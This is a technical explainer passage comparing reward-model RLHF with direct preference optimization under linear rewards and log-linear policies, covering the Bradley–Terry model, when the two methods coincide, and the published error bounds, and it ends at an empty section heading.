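# Statistical comparison of reward-model RLHF and direct preference optimization under log-linear policies

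## What are the two methods, and what is being compared?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. Comparing two responses is usually easier than writing an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons and use them to adjust a model that already follows instructions. The older method, two-stage RLHF, first fits a reward model, which assigns a score to any response, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons.

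Both methods start from the same data and have the same objective, but they can return different models when the number of comparisons is limited. There is a small body of theoretical work on which method has less error and under what conditions, much of it in a simplified setting where rewards are linear and policies are log-linear.

### Prompts, responses and comparisons

A prompt x is the text a user supplies, and a response y is a text the model might return. A policy π assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses, so a language model is a policy. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, producing a record (x, y_w, y_l) of the prompt, the winner and the loser. A preference dataset holds n such records.

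*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments on the output of many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator chose that answer. The record contains the annotator's choice but no score for either response.

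To get from such records to a score, both methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It posits a true reward r*(x, y) that nobody observes, and sets the probability that y beats y′ to

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ( r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so equal rewards give a 50% chance of winning, a reward difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The model treats all annotators as sharing one reward, which is a strong assumption about human taste.

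The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves all the winning probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine a reward only up to a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this ambiguity does not change the best policy under the objective that both methods share.

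### Two-stage RLHF

The first stage fits a reward model r to the n comparisons by maximum likelihood. Among all reward functions in some chosen class, it picks the one that makes the observed outcomes most probable, which means minimizing

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

with the sum running over the records. Suppose annotators compare the same two responses 100 times and the first wins 73 times. Maximum likelihood puts the reward difference at log(73/27), about 0.99. If the true difference is 1, an estimate from 100 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.23, and an estimate from 10,000 comparisons has one of about 0.023. A hundred times the data buys ten times the accuracy, which is the familiar 1/√n law.

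The second stage takes the fitted reward r̂ and looks for the policy that maximizes

E_x [ E_{y∼π} r̂(x, y) − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ μ(·|x) ) ].

Here μ is the reference policy, normally the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π ‖ μ) is the average of log(π/μ) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that μ rarely produces. The KL weight β controls how strongly π is penalized for moving away from μ. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and that without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

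This objective has an exact solution. With the true reward in place of the fitted one, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = μ(y|x) · exp( r*(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of μ(y|x) · exp(r*(x, y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms gives r* = β log(π*/μ) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for the reward turns the objective, for each prompt, into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when π equals π*.

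For example, suppose a prompt has two responses with true rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy produces each half the time. At β = 0.5, the solution π* gives the better response with probability 0.88. That probability falls to 0.55 at β = 5, where the penalty dominates, and exceeds 0.9999 at β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible response, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. They most often use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them with r̂ and updates the policy in small, clipped steps. The second stage needs prompts but no human labels, so it can also use prompts that no annotator has seen.

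### Direct preference optimization

DPO comes from running the closed-form solution backwards. Since r*(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x), the reward is already there in the optimal policy, apart from a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley–Terry model that term appears in both rewards and cancels in the difference, so that

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( β log[π*(y_w|x)/μ(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x)/μ(y_l|x)] ).

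The intractable Z(x) is gone. Rafailov and colleagues then replace π* by a trainable policy π_θ with parameters θ and apply maximum likelihood again. The DPO loss is

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/μ(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/μ(y_l|x)] ).

Computing the direct preference optimization loss takes only the probabilities of the two recorded responses under the policy and the reference. Training does not require sampling or fitting a second model.

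The DPO loss is the same likelihood that the first stage of RLHF uses, with the policy's implicit reward, β log(π_θ/μ), in place of the reward model. In the toy case at β = 0.5, the implicit rewards of π* are 0.28 for the better response and −0.72 for the worse. The true rewards are 1 and 0, so both implicit rewards are lower by 0.72, which is β log Z, and their difference is still 1. A gradient step on the loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight on this step is large when the implicit reward orders the pair wrongly and close to zero when it orders the pair correctly by a wide margin.

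Rafailov and colleagues also show that the change of variables loses nothing in principle. If μ gives every response a positive probability and the policy can take any form, then for any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that equals it up to a constant per prompt. In practice, both policies and reward models have a limited form, so the two methods use the same data to search different families of reward functions, which leads to most of the differences between them.

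### Linear rewards and log-linear policies

To prove anything about error, a theorist has to specify those families. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, chose the simplest pair that still keeps the reward and the policy distinct. A linear reward has the form

r(x, y) = ω · φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is a list of d_R numbers, the reward features, that describe the prompt and response, and ω is a list of d_R weights to learn. The number d_R is the reward dimension. A log-linear policy has the form

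π_θ(y|x) = exp( θ · ψ(x, y) ) / (the sum of the same expression over all responses),

with d_P policy features ψ and d_P weights θ; d_P is the policy dimension. Nika and colleagues assume finite sets of prompts and responses, rewards between 0 and 1, and a cap on the length of the feature and weight vectors.

The linear reward resembles reward models used in practice. Reward models for language typically consist of a pretrained network whose last layer feeds a single linear scoring head, so φ corresponds to the network's internal summary of the text. Liu and colleagues list the size of this summary for a range of models, including 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. The theory makes the idealized assumption that φ stays fixed, whereas developers commonly train the whole network along with the head.

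With a linear reward, the first stage of RLHF becomes logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The predictors are the feature differences φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l) and the coefficients are ω. If a feature has the same value for both responses in every pair, it drops out, and its weight can't be estimated from the data.

DPO turns into logistic regression too, and this is the main reason for studying the log-linear case. The logarithm of a log-linear policy is θ · ψ(x, y) minus the log of the normalizing sum, and that sum is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels, and the expression inside σ in the DPO loss reduces to

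β θ · ( ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l) ) − β log[ μ(y_w|x)/μ(y_l|x) ].

The first part is linear in θ. The second is a known number for each pair, which statisticians call an offset. (Nika and colleagues omit the factor β from the offset, but Rafailov and colleagues include it in their definition of the loss.) If the reference policy is also log-linear, with weights θ_μ, the two parts combine into β(θ − θ_μ) · ( ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l) ).

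With log-linear policies, the DPO loss is convex in θ, so an optimizer cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum. The loss's curvature also depends on the feature differences in a way that can be analyzed. Other policy classes lack these advantages. Nika and colleagues show that the DPO loss is not smooth, in the sense their proof requires, for tabular policies, which have a separate parameter for every prompt and response.

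The log-linear class can also contain the closed-form solution. If the reference policy is log-linear and the true reward is linear, then π* is proportional to exp( θ_μ · ψ + ω* · φ/β ), where ω* holds the true reward weights. This policy is also log-linear if the policy features can express everything the reward features can. A model class is called realizable when it contains the truth, as here, and misspecified when it does not. When the reward and policy features are the same (φ = ψ), the two methods run logistic regressions on the same predictors, so they may be the same estimator.

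The two dimensions can differ. For InstructGPT, OpenAI paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* to argue that the two model classes differ in what they can represent.

The log-linear setting departs furthest from practice in treating a whole response as a single choice from a set, with one normalizing sum per prompt. A language model writes token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each step has a normalizing sum that depends on the text so far. If two responses first differ at their fourth token, they share the sums for the first four steps, which cancel in the ratio of their probabilities. From the fifth step on, the preceding texts differ, so the sums generally do not cancel.

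### Two ways to score a policy

Two gaps measure how good a returned policy is. Let V(π) be the true reward of π's responses, averaged over prompts and responses, and let π_opt be the policy that always gives the highest-reward response. The unregularized gap of a policy π is V(π_opt) − V(π). The regularized gap counts the KL penalty as part of the value. It is V_β(π*) − V_β(π), where V_β(π) = V(π) − β KL(π ‖ μ) and the KL divergence is now averaged over prompts. By the identity used in the proof of the closed form, the regularized gap equals β KL(π ‖ π*).

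The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. In the toy case at β = 0.5:

| Policy | Probability of the better response | Unregularized gap | Regularized gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy μ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Closed-form solution π* | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Always the better response, π_opt | 1.00 | 0 | 0.06 |

How far apart can they be? Subtracting one definition from the other leaves V(π_opt) − V_β(π*) − β KL(π ‖ μ). Because π* maximizes the penalized value, V_β(π*) is at least V(π_opt) − β KL(π_opt ‖ μ). The unregularized gap therefore exceeds the regularized gap by at most

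β KL(π_opt ‖ μ) − β KL(π ‖ μ).

Nika and colleagues prove this and a matching lower bound with π* in place of π_opt. The discrepancy is therefore of order β times a KL divergence, which is small only when the reference policy μ already gives the best responses a reasonable probability. If μ produces the best response to a prompt one time in a million, the divergence for that prompt is log(1,000,000), about 13.8. At β = 0.1, the bound on the discrepancy is then about 1.4, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

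The literature has not settled on one measure. Nika and colleagues report the unregularized gap because it measures how well a policy does on the true reward, and they include the discrepancy as an extra term for both methods. Shi and colleagues report the regularized gap because both methods optimize it and because the unregularized gap contains a bias that no amount of data removes. In the toy case, the unregularized gap at β = 0.5 is still 0.12 with unlimited comparisons.

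The choice between the unregularized and regularized gaps matters most for claims about β. The unregularized gap includes the reward lost to regularization, which shrinks as a smaller β brings π* closer to π_opt. The regularized gap uses a different target policy at each β, so a gap of 0.05 at one β is not comparable to a gap of 0.05 at another. It gives a cleaner comparison of two methods at a fixed β, but it cannot guide the choice of β.

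### What a bound establishes

Since nobody knows r*, nobody can compute either gap for a real model. Theorists prove bounds that hold for every problem satisfying their assumptions.

An upper bound typically guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the n comparisons, the method's gap is at most an expression in n, the dimension d and β. Papers write this expression as O(·), dropping constant factors. With a bound of O(√(d/n)), for instance, four times the data halves the bound on the gap, and a problem with twice the dimension needs twice the data for the same guarantee.

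An upper bound may be loose, because a method can do better than the best known proof shows. So a smaller upper bound for method A than for method B does not show that A is better. Showing that also requires a lower bound for B that is larger than A's upper bound.

The strongest kind of lower bound is the minimax lower bound. It means that for every estimator, or rule for turning n comparisons into a policy, at least one problem in the class makes the gap at least as large as the stated expression. In symbols, it is a lower bound on inf sup (gap), where the infimum is over rules and the supremum is over problems. When a method's upper bound matches the minimax lower bound up to constants, that shared expression is the minimax rate for the class, and no other method can improve on it across the whole class by more than a constant factor. The notation Θ(·) means that the upper and lower bounds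 match in this way, and a tilde over the letter hides logarithmic factors.

In comparing RLHF and DPO, a lower bound for one method on one constructed example is weaker than a minimax bound, because the method may still do well on other problems. A minimax rate is also specific to a class of problems. If the class is narrowed, for example to rewards that depend on only a few features, a method that can exploit the restriction may achieve a faster rate.

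Bounds also depend on which pairs the annotators saw. Under the linear Bradley–Terry model, a comparison gives information only along the direction in which the features of its two responses differ. Liu and colleagues give the amount as p(1 − p) times the squared size of that difference, where p is the probability that the first response wins, so a pair whose winner is nearly certain gives almost no information. Directions along which no pair differs stay unknown however large n becomes, and every bound contains some factor for how well the data cover the feature directions.

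Nika and colleagues and Shi and colleagues use "exact optimization" differently. Nika and colleagues use it when an oracle perfectly solves each method's minimization or maximization problem on the n available comparisons. The methods' error in this case still shrinks as n grows, and "approximate optimization" adds the error that remains after a finite number of gradient steps. Shi and colleagues use "exact optimization" when both methods have infinitely many comparisons as well as a perfect solver, so only the limits of the model classes can make the methods differ. Their "approximate optimization" is the case of finite data, which Nika and colleagues would call exact.

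## Do the two methods return the same policy when they share features?

Two-stage RLHF and DPO return exactly the same policy when the reward and the policy use the same features, both methods solve their optimization problems fully, and neither has a constraint that the other lacks. This holds for any set of comparisons, however small.

### The change of variables

The proof assumes that the reward and policy features are the same (φ = ψ), that the reference policy μ is log-linear with weights θ_μ, and that the weight vectors ω and θ can take any value in ℝ^d. For comparison i, let Δ_i be the winner's features minus the loser's.

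Comparison i adds −log σ(ω · Δ_i) to the reward-fitting loss and −log σ(β(θ − θ_μ) · Δ_i) to the DPO loss. Now set

ω = β(θ − θ_μ).

The two contributions become equal for each comparison, so the two losses, which sum these contributions, are equal at every pair of matching weights. This step does not depend on n, on which pairs the annotators saw, or on whether the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices correctly.

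For any β > 0, the substitution is invertible, with θ = θ_μ + ω/β. So ω̂ minimizes the reward-fitting loss if and only if θ̂ = θ_μ + ω̂/β minimizes the DPO loss.

Stage two of RLHF remains. Its best policy for the fitted reward r̂ = ω̂ · ψ is proportional to μ · exp(r̂/β). Writing out μ gives

exp( θ_μ · ψ ) · exp( ω̂ · ψ/β ) = exp( (θ_μ + ω̂/β) · ψ ) = exp( θ̂ · ψ ),

which is the DPO policy. The closed form is the best of all policies, log-linear or not, so RLHF loses nothing by searching only log-linear ones.

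Identical policies have the same regularized and unregularized gaps on every dataset. The error rates that Nika and colleagues prove for the two methods have different formulas even when the dimensions are equal. When the methods share features, that difference can only come from the proofs or from side constraints.

If log μ is not a linear combination of the features, a policy proportional to exp(θ · ψ) has the implicit reward βθ · ψ − β log μ, and no linear reward can represent the second term. Shi and colleagues avoid this by defining policies as proportional to μ · exp(θ · ψ). The policy then equals μ at θ = 0, the substitution simplifies to ω = βθ, and the proof holds for any μ that gives every response a positive probability.

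### Two responses and one hundred comparisons

Suppose a prompt has two responses, a and b, and one feature that is 1 for a and 0 for b. The reference policy produces each response half the time, so θ_μ = 0. The KL weight is 0.5, and a wins 73 of 100 comparisons.

The counts are the same as in the earlier maximum likelihood example, so the fitted reward weight is again ω̂ = log(73/27) ≈ 0.995. After stage two, the odds of a against b are exp(0.995/0.5) ≈ 7.31, so π(a) ≈ 0.88.

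DPO minimizes the same loss with 0.5θ in place of ω. The minimum is at 0.5θ = 0.995, so θ̂ = 1.989. The odds of a under this policy are exp(1.989) = 7.31, and π(a) is again 0.88.

The two methods also make the same mistakes. If a had won only 60 times in the sample by chance, both would have returned π(a) = 0.69. If the reference policy had produced a only 20% of the time, both would have returned π(a) = 0.65 with the same 73 wins.

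Changing β changes the policy but not the fitted reward:

| KL weight β | Fitted reward weight ω̂ | DPO weight θ̂ | π(a), both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 1.989 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 9.946 | 0.99995 |

At β = 1 with a uniform reference, the policy simply reproduces the annotators' win rate. A smaller β exaggerates it.

### When the features differ but overlap

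The reward and policy features can differ as long as their weighted sums produce the same set of functions. Suppose the reward features are a politeness score s and a length score t, while the policy features are s + t and s − t. Any weighted sum of one pair is also a weighted sum of the other, so the change of variables still works after a change of coordinates, and both methods return the same policy.

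Lemma 4.1 of Nika and colleagues covers a weaker relation, in which the span of the policy features contains the span of the reward features. Under this condition, π* is log-linear if the true reward is linear and μ is log-linear.

The condition as printed requires the column space of the reward feature matrix Φ to lie inside the column space of the policy feature matrix Ψ. But Φ has d_R rows and Ψ has d_P rows, with one column for each prompt-response pair. When d_R ≠ d_P, their columns have different lengths, so neither column space can contain the other.

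When the dimensions are equal, the printed condition can hold while the conclusion fails. Suppose there are three responses a, b and c, a uniform reference policy, a reward feature that is 1 only for a, and a policy feature that is 1 only for b. Both column spaces are the whole real line, so the condition holds. But a policy built on the second feature must give a and c equal probability, while π* gives a the highest probability whenever the reward weight is positive.

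The condition should be that every reward feature is a weighted sum of policy features. The proof requires weights θ* that solve Ψᵀ(θ* − θ_μ) = Φᵀω* (the right-hand side should also be divided by β, which does not affect whether a solution exists). Each row of Φ and Ψ lists one feature's values over all prompts and responses, so the condition puts the row space of Φ inside the row space of Ψ, and a solution then exists for every ω*. The condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because a mismatch that is constant across the responses to a prompt disappears when the policy is normalized.

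Lemma 4.1 ensures that DPO can represent π*, but it does not make the two estimators equal. If the policy features can also represent functions that the reward features cannot, DPO fits extra directions to the same comparisons and generally returns a different policy from RLHF. The two methods match in finite samples only if each set of features can be written as linear combinations of the other.

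### Equivalence beyond linear models

The change of variables is a special case of a more general result. The two methods return the same policy whenever the reward class consists exactly of the implicit rewards β log(π/μ) of the policies in the policy class, up to a constant per prompt. Such reward and policy classes are known as isomorphic. Reward fitting and DPO then maximize the same likelihood over the same functions, so the fitted reward is r̂ = β log(π̂/μ) up to a constant per prompt, where π̂ is the DPO policy. Stage two then returns π̂, by the argument that proved the closed form.

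Shi and colleagues credit this result to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which contains two theorems stating it. Theorem 2.2 covers the case without a reference policy, where stage two rewards entropy (randomness) instead of penalizing distance from μ. It requires exact optimization and isomorphic classes, but neither class has to contain the truth. Swamy and colleagues summarize the result by saying that maximum likelihood "is invariant to reparameterization".

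Theorem 2.3 adds the reference policy and assumes that the chosen policy class contains the best-fitting policy among all policies, both with and without the reference term in the loss. This is a strong assumption, and a log-linear class often violates it on finite data. For example, if three responses have a single feature equal to 0, 1 and 2, a log-linear policy must have the same probability ratio between the first and second responses as between the second and third, and real win counts will rarely fit that constraint. The linear change of variables does not need the assumption, because the normalized product of two log-linear policies is also log-linear.

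Swamy and colleagues also describe the two stages geometrically. Stage one finds the reward whose predicted choices are closest to the recorded ones, and stage two finds the policy in the class closest, in KL divergence, to the ideal policy for that reward. If the class already contains the ideal policy, stage two returns it unchanged. They add that fitting a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons, and that sampling from the policy cannot create any. On this argument, any advantage for RLHF must come from the difference between the two model classes or from how developers carry out the optimization.

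A reward model and a DPO policy can start from the same network and still express different sets of rewards, so the reward and policy classes need not be isomorphic. As Swamy and colleagues point out, a reward model's scoring head produces one number after the network has read the whole response, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities over tokens.

Shi and colleagues prove two results for infinite data. If the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains π*, both methods reach the best possible regularized value, even if the classes differ in size (Proposition 1). If the classes are isomorphic but contain neither the true reward nor π*, the methods still reach the same value, though not the best one (Proposition 6).

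Proposition 1 relies on both methods recovering the truth, which finite data do not allow, so the policies can differ at any finite n. Proposition 6 still holds with finite data, because its proof only compares two maximizations over one class, and the argument still works when the average over recorded comparisons replaces the average over all possible ones. The proof also does not use the assumption that the classes are misspecified.

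For the linear model, Shi and colleagues remark that "there is no difference in sample complexity", meaning that both methods need the same number of comparisons for a given accuracy. Their remark concerns the two optimal weight vectors, which are equal. The change of variables proves the stronger result that the fitted weights match on every dataset.

### What breaks the match

The analysis so far assumes that both methods reach the minimum of the plain loss over all weight vectors. Practical training departs from this in several ways, and the two-response example (β = 0.5, uniform μ unless stated) shows how much each departure matters.

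**Norm limits.** Nika and colleagues limit the length of ω to F and the length of θ to B. Under the change of variables, the limit on θ becomes a limit of βB on the distance between ω and −βθ_μ. The two limits allow the same values of ω only if θ_μ = 0 and F = βB. With F = B = 1, the best fit of 0.995 is within RLHF's limit, so RLHF returns π(a) = 0.88. DPO is limited to θ = 1, which gives 0.73.

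Their requirement that the reward lie between 0 and 1 has a similar effect, because it keeps ω between 0 and 1 here. If a wins 80 of 100 comparisons, the unrestricted estimate of ω is 1.39 and DPO returns π(a) = 0.94, while RLHF is limited to ω = 1 and returns π(a) = 0.88. The limit helps if the true rewards lie in that range. DPO could benefit in the same way if its implicit rewards were limited to the same range.

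**Ridge penalties.** A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the squared length of the weights to the loss, which pulls them toward zero. A reward model with zero weights gives every response the same reward, so stage two returns the reference policy, whereas a DPO policy with zero weights is uniform. If there are two responses and μ produces a 20% of the time, a very heavy penalty gives π(a) = 0.20 for RLHF and 0.50 for DPO. To match a reward-model penalty of λ‖ω‖², DPO would need λβ²‖θ − θ_μ‖², which pulls θ toward the reference weights θ_μ and is weaker when β is small.

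**Clipped rewards.** A developer may clip the fitted reward before stage two so that extreme scores don't dominate training. Clipping at 0.5 lowers the reward of a from 0.995 to 0.5 and π(a) from 0.88 to 0.73, while DPO's policy doesn't change. The effect of clipping also depends on an arbitrary choice of feature values. If the feature were +½ for a and −½ for b, the fit would be the same, but the rewards would be about 0.498 and −0.498, and clipping at 0.5 would do nothing.

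If answer a wins every comparison, the data are separable, so a larger ω always fits better and no finite estimate exists. This can easily happen in small samples. When a's true chance of winning is 73%, it wins all of ten comparisons about 4% of the time. As training continues, both methods move toward always answering a at any β, so the KL penalty does not prevent this.

If there are at least as many features as comparisons and the feature differences are linearly independent, some weight vector gives every winner a higher score than its loser, and scaling that vector up drives the loss to zero. Nika and colleagues describe having fewer comparisons than features (n < d) as the usual situation for large language models. In that situation the plain losses generally have no minimum, so what each method returns depends on the limits F and B or on when training stops.

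The two methods can return different policies when the comparisons don't determine every weight. Suppose a third response c has its own feature, but annotators only ever compared a with b. The comparisons then leave c's weight undetermined, so each loss has a line of minimizers. The two lines match, but two training runs may end at different points. DPO training normally starts from the reference policy and leaves c's weight at its reference value, which gives π(a) = 0.79 and π(c) = 0.11. If the reward weights start at random values and c's happens to be 1, stage two of RLHF returns π(a) = 0.47 and π(c) = 0.47.

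Stage two can be ambiguous in the same way. If it uses only a few prompts, several weight vectors may give the same policy on those prompts but different policies elsewhere.

**Early stopping.** Two runs of gradient descent follow matching paths only if their starting points and step sizes match. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to θ is β times the gradient with respect to ω, and a change in θ moves the implicit reward by β times that change. With equal step sizes, a DPO step therefore moves the implicit reward β² times as far as a reward-model step moves its reward, or one hundredth as far at β = 0.1. Nika and colleagues use a step size of order 1/β² for DPO, which cancels this factor.

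In the example, one step of size 1 from the reference policy takes the reward weight to 0.23, and solving stage two exactly then gives π(a) = 0.61. One DPO step of the same size gives π(a) = 0.53. Using PPO for stage two adds another difference, because PPO stops before it reaches the closed-form solution.

The guarantees of Nika and colleagues assume that the two stages of RLHF use independent data, and they describe splitting the dataset in two as the standard approach. Splitting 100 comparisons evenly leaves 50 for the reward model and increases its standard error by about 40%. DPO trained on all 100 would then be more accurate than RLHF on the split data, even with shared features. The second stage needs only prompts, so a developer with shared features has no reason to withhold labeled comparisons from the reward model.

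### Can only RLHF set the KL weight to zero?

Nika and colleagues argue that RLHF can remove the reward lost to regularization by effectively setting β = 0, but that DPO cannot because β is in the denominator of its error bound. They conclude that the best β for DPO is of order √(d_P/n).

The claim is correct about training. At β = 0 the DPO loss equals log 2 for every policy, so minimizing it does not select a policy. Stage one of RLHF does not involve β, and stage two at β = 0 reduces to finding the response with the highest fitted reward.

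But β does two jobs in DPO. It sets the scale of the implicit reward during fitting, and it sets how sharply the returned policy favors high-reward responses. These can be separated after training. Suppose DPO has produced π̂ at some β above zero. Its implicit reward, β log(π̂/μ), is a fitted reward like any other, and the best policy for that reward at a new KL weight β′ is proportional to

μ(y|x) · ( π̂(y|x)/μ(y|x) )^(β/β′).

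For log-linear policies, this only requires arithmetic on the weights, θ′ = θ_μ + (β/β′)(θ̂ − θ_μ). In the two-response example, training at β = 0.5 and sharpening to β′ = 0.1 raises the odds from 7.31 to 7.31⁵, or about 20,900. The result is the policy in the table's last row, which RLHF also returns at β = 0.1. As β′ falls to zero, the policy picks the response with the largest ratio π̂/μ, as RLHF does at β = 0.

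Sharpening has to use the ratio of π̂ to the reference policy μ. Suppose μ produces a only 5% of the time. With 73 wins for a, DPO at β = 0.5 returns π̂(a) = 0.28, so always choosing the most likely response, a common way to run a language model, would still give b. Sharpening through the implicit reward gives a, because DPO raised the probability of a more than fivefold and lowered that of b.

With shared features, exact optimization and no side constraints, DPO can reach β = 0 just as RLHF can. The fitted reward differences are the same at every training β, so a developer can choose the policy's sharpness after training. The trade-off behind DPO's "best" β arises from using the same β both to train and to set the policy's sharpness.

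Setting β = 0 can be a poor choice. In the example with response c, the reward model kept c's starting value of 1. This is slightly more than 0.995, so RLHF at β = 0 always answers c, even though no annotator compared c with anything. The KL penalty guards against this kind of error, and both methods lose that protection as β goes to zero.

The argument is weaker for real language models for two reasons. First, the set of available implicit rewards depends on β because of the normalizing sums at each token. The β used in training therefore affects the fitted reward, and sharpening afterwards does not undo that. Second, sampling from the sharpened policy requires a sum over all possible responses. A developer can still draw several responses from μ and keep the one with the highest implicit reward, which requires only each response's probability under the two models.

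## What error bounds have been proved for each method?

When the reward and policy features differ, the change of variables no longer ties the two methods together, and a theorist has to bound the error of each method separately. Nika and colleagues did this for linear rewards and log-linear policies with exact optimization. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds on the unregularized gap are

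RLHF (Theorem 4.1): Λ_R √(d_R/n) + D,

DPO (Theorem 4.2): Λ_P d_P/(βn) + D.

Λ_R and Λ_P are large when the recorded pairs cover the feature directions poorly. D is the returned policy's unregularized gap minus its regularized gap, so the rest of each bound applies to the regularized gap. That part shrinks like 1/√n for RLHF and like 1/n for DPO, but the DPO bound has β in the denominator and depends on the policy dimension instead of the reward dimension. Nika and colleagues state both results with Θ, so they also claim matching lower bounds. Whether DPO's faster rate is a real advantage depends partly on those lower bounds.

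### Assumptions and constants

Both theorems assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that the true reward is linear with weights of length at most F, and that an oracle solves every training problem exactly. All feature vectors have length at most 1. Theorem 4.2 also assumes the conditions of Lemma 4.1, which ensure that the policy class contains π*. Theorem 4.1 lists only the condition on the reward, but its proof also requires the policy class to contain the closed-form solution for the fitted reward.

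Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response in this setting can beat another with probability above σ(1), or about 73%. Real comparisons can be far more one-sided, such as one between a correct answer and gibberish.

To define Λ_R, let Δ_i be the winner's reward features minus the loser's in comparison i, and let M_R be the average of the matrices Δ_iΔ_iᵀ over the n comparisons. For any direction v, the number v · M_R v is the average of (v · Δ_i)², which measures how much the recorded pairs differ along v. If m_R is the smallest eigenvalue of M_R, then

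Λ_R = 1/√(m_R + λ),

where λ is a small positive number. Λ_P has the same definition with policy features. Neither training method uses λ. It appears only in the analysis, so a theorist can choose it freely.

Suppose 99 of 100 pairs differ by 1 only in a politeness feature, and the other pair differs by 1 only in a length feature. The eigenvalues of M_R are 0.99 and 0.01, so Λ_R is about 10. If the pairs were split evenly between the two features, Λ_R would be 1.4 and the bound would be seven times smaller.

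Λ_R also depends on the dimension. The difference between two vectors of length at most 1 has length at most 2, so the eigenvalues of M_R add up to at most 4, and the smallest is at most 4/d_R. When λ is negligible, Λ_R is therefore at least √d_R/2, whichever pairs the annotators see. The RLHF bound then grows at least as fast as d_R/√n. Nika and colleagues describe its growth as √d_R, which is correct only if Λ_R stays fixed as the dimension rises.

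With its constants restored, the RLHF bound is of order

Λ_R √( (d_R + log(6/δ))/(S_R² n) + λF² ) + D, where S_R = 1/(2 + e^(2F) + e^(−2F)).

The curvature constant S_R is the information factor p(1 − p) for two rewards that differ by 2F, the largest difference that the caps on the feature and weight lengths allow. S_R shrinks exponentially with F:

| Cap F on the reward weights | S_R | Factor by which 1/S_R multiplies the error bound | Factor in the comparisons needed |
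|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 57 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 405 | 164,000 |
| 5 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 485 million |

These factors are much larger than necessary. Rewards between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so p(1 − p) is at least 0.197 for every pair, whatever the value of F. Nika and colleagues define their reward class to have this range, so 0.197 can replace S_R throughout as long as the fitted reward stays within it.

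### The proof for two-stage RLHF

Let r̂ be the fitted reward and π̂ the policy that stage two returns. Write V* for the KL-penalized value under the true reward and V̂ for the same value under the fitted one. The regularized gap, V*(π*) − V*(π̂), splits into three brackets:

[ V*(π*) − V̂(π*) ] + [ V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂) ] + [ V̂(π̂) − V*(π̂) ].

The middle bracket is at most zero, because π̂ maximizes V̂. Each outer bracket compares a single policy under two rewards, so its KL penalties cancel. The outer brackets add up to

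(ω* − ω̂) · (u* − û),

where u* and û are the average reward features of responses from π* and π̂. An error in the reward weights therefore costs something only along directions in which the two policies' average features differ.

The next step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. Nika and colleagues measure the lengths with the matrix M_R + λI, where I is the identity matrix, and get the bound

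√( (u* − û) · (M_R + λI)⁻¹ (u* − û) ) × √( (ω* − ω̂) · (M_R + λI) (ω* − ω̂) ).

The left-hand factor is at most 2Λ_R, since u* and û have length at most 1. Apart from λ, the right-hand factor is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences on the recorded pairs. So Λ_R converts error on the pairs annotators saw into error on the responses the policies produce. The bound 2Λ_R is a worst case, since u* and û get closer as the fitted reward improves.

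Nika and colleagues add another term, of order √(log(6/δ)/n), because stage two maximizes over a sample of prompts rather than the whole prompt distribution. They derive it from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of a fixed function over a random sample, but the policy from stage two may depend on that same sample. If stage two returns the closed-form solution for r̂, the term is unnecessary, because that solution is optimal at every prompt. If stage two instead returns another policy that is optimal on the sampled prompts, a valid bound would have to hold for every policy it might return, which would probably bring the policy dimension into the RLHF bound.

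### How accurately does maximum likelihood recover the reward?

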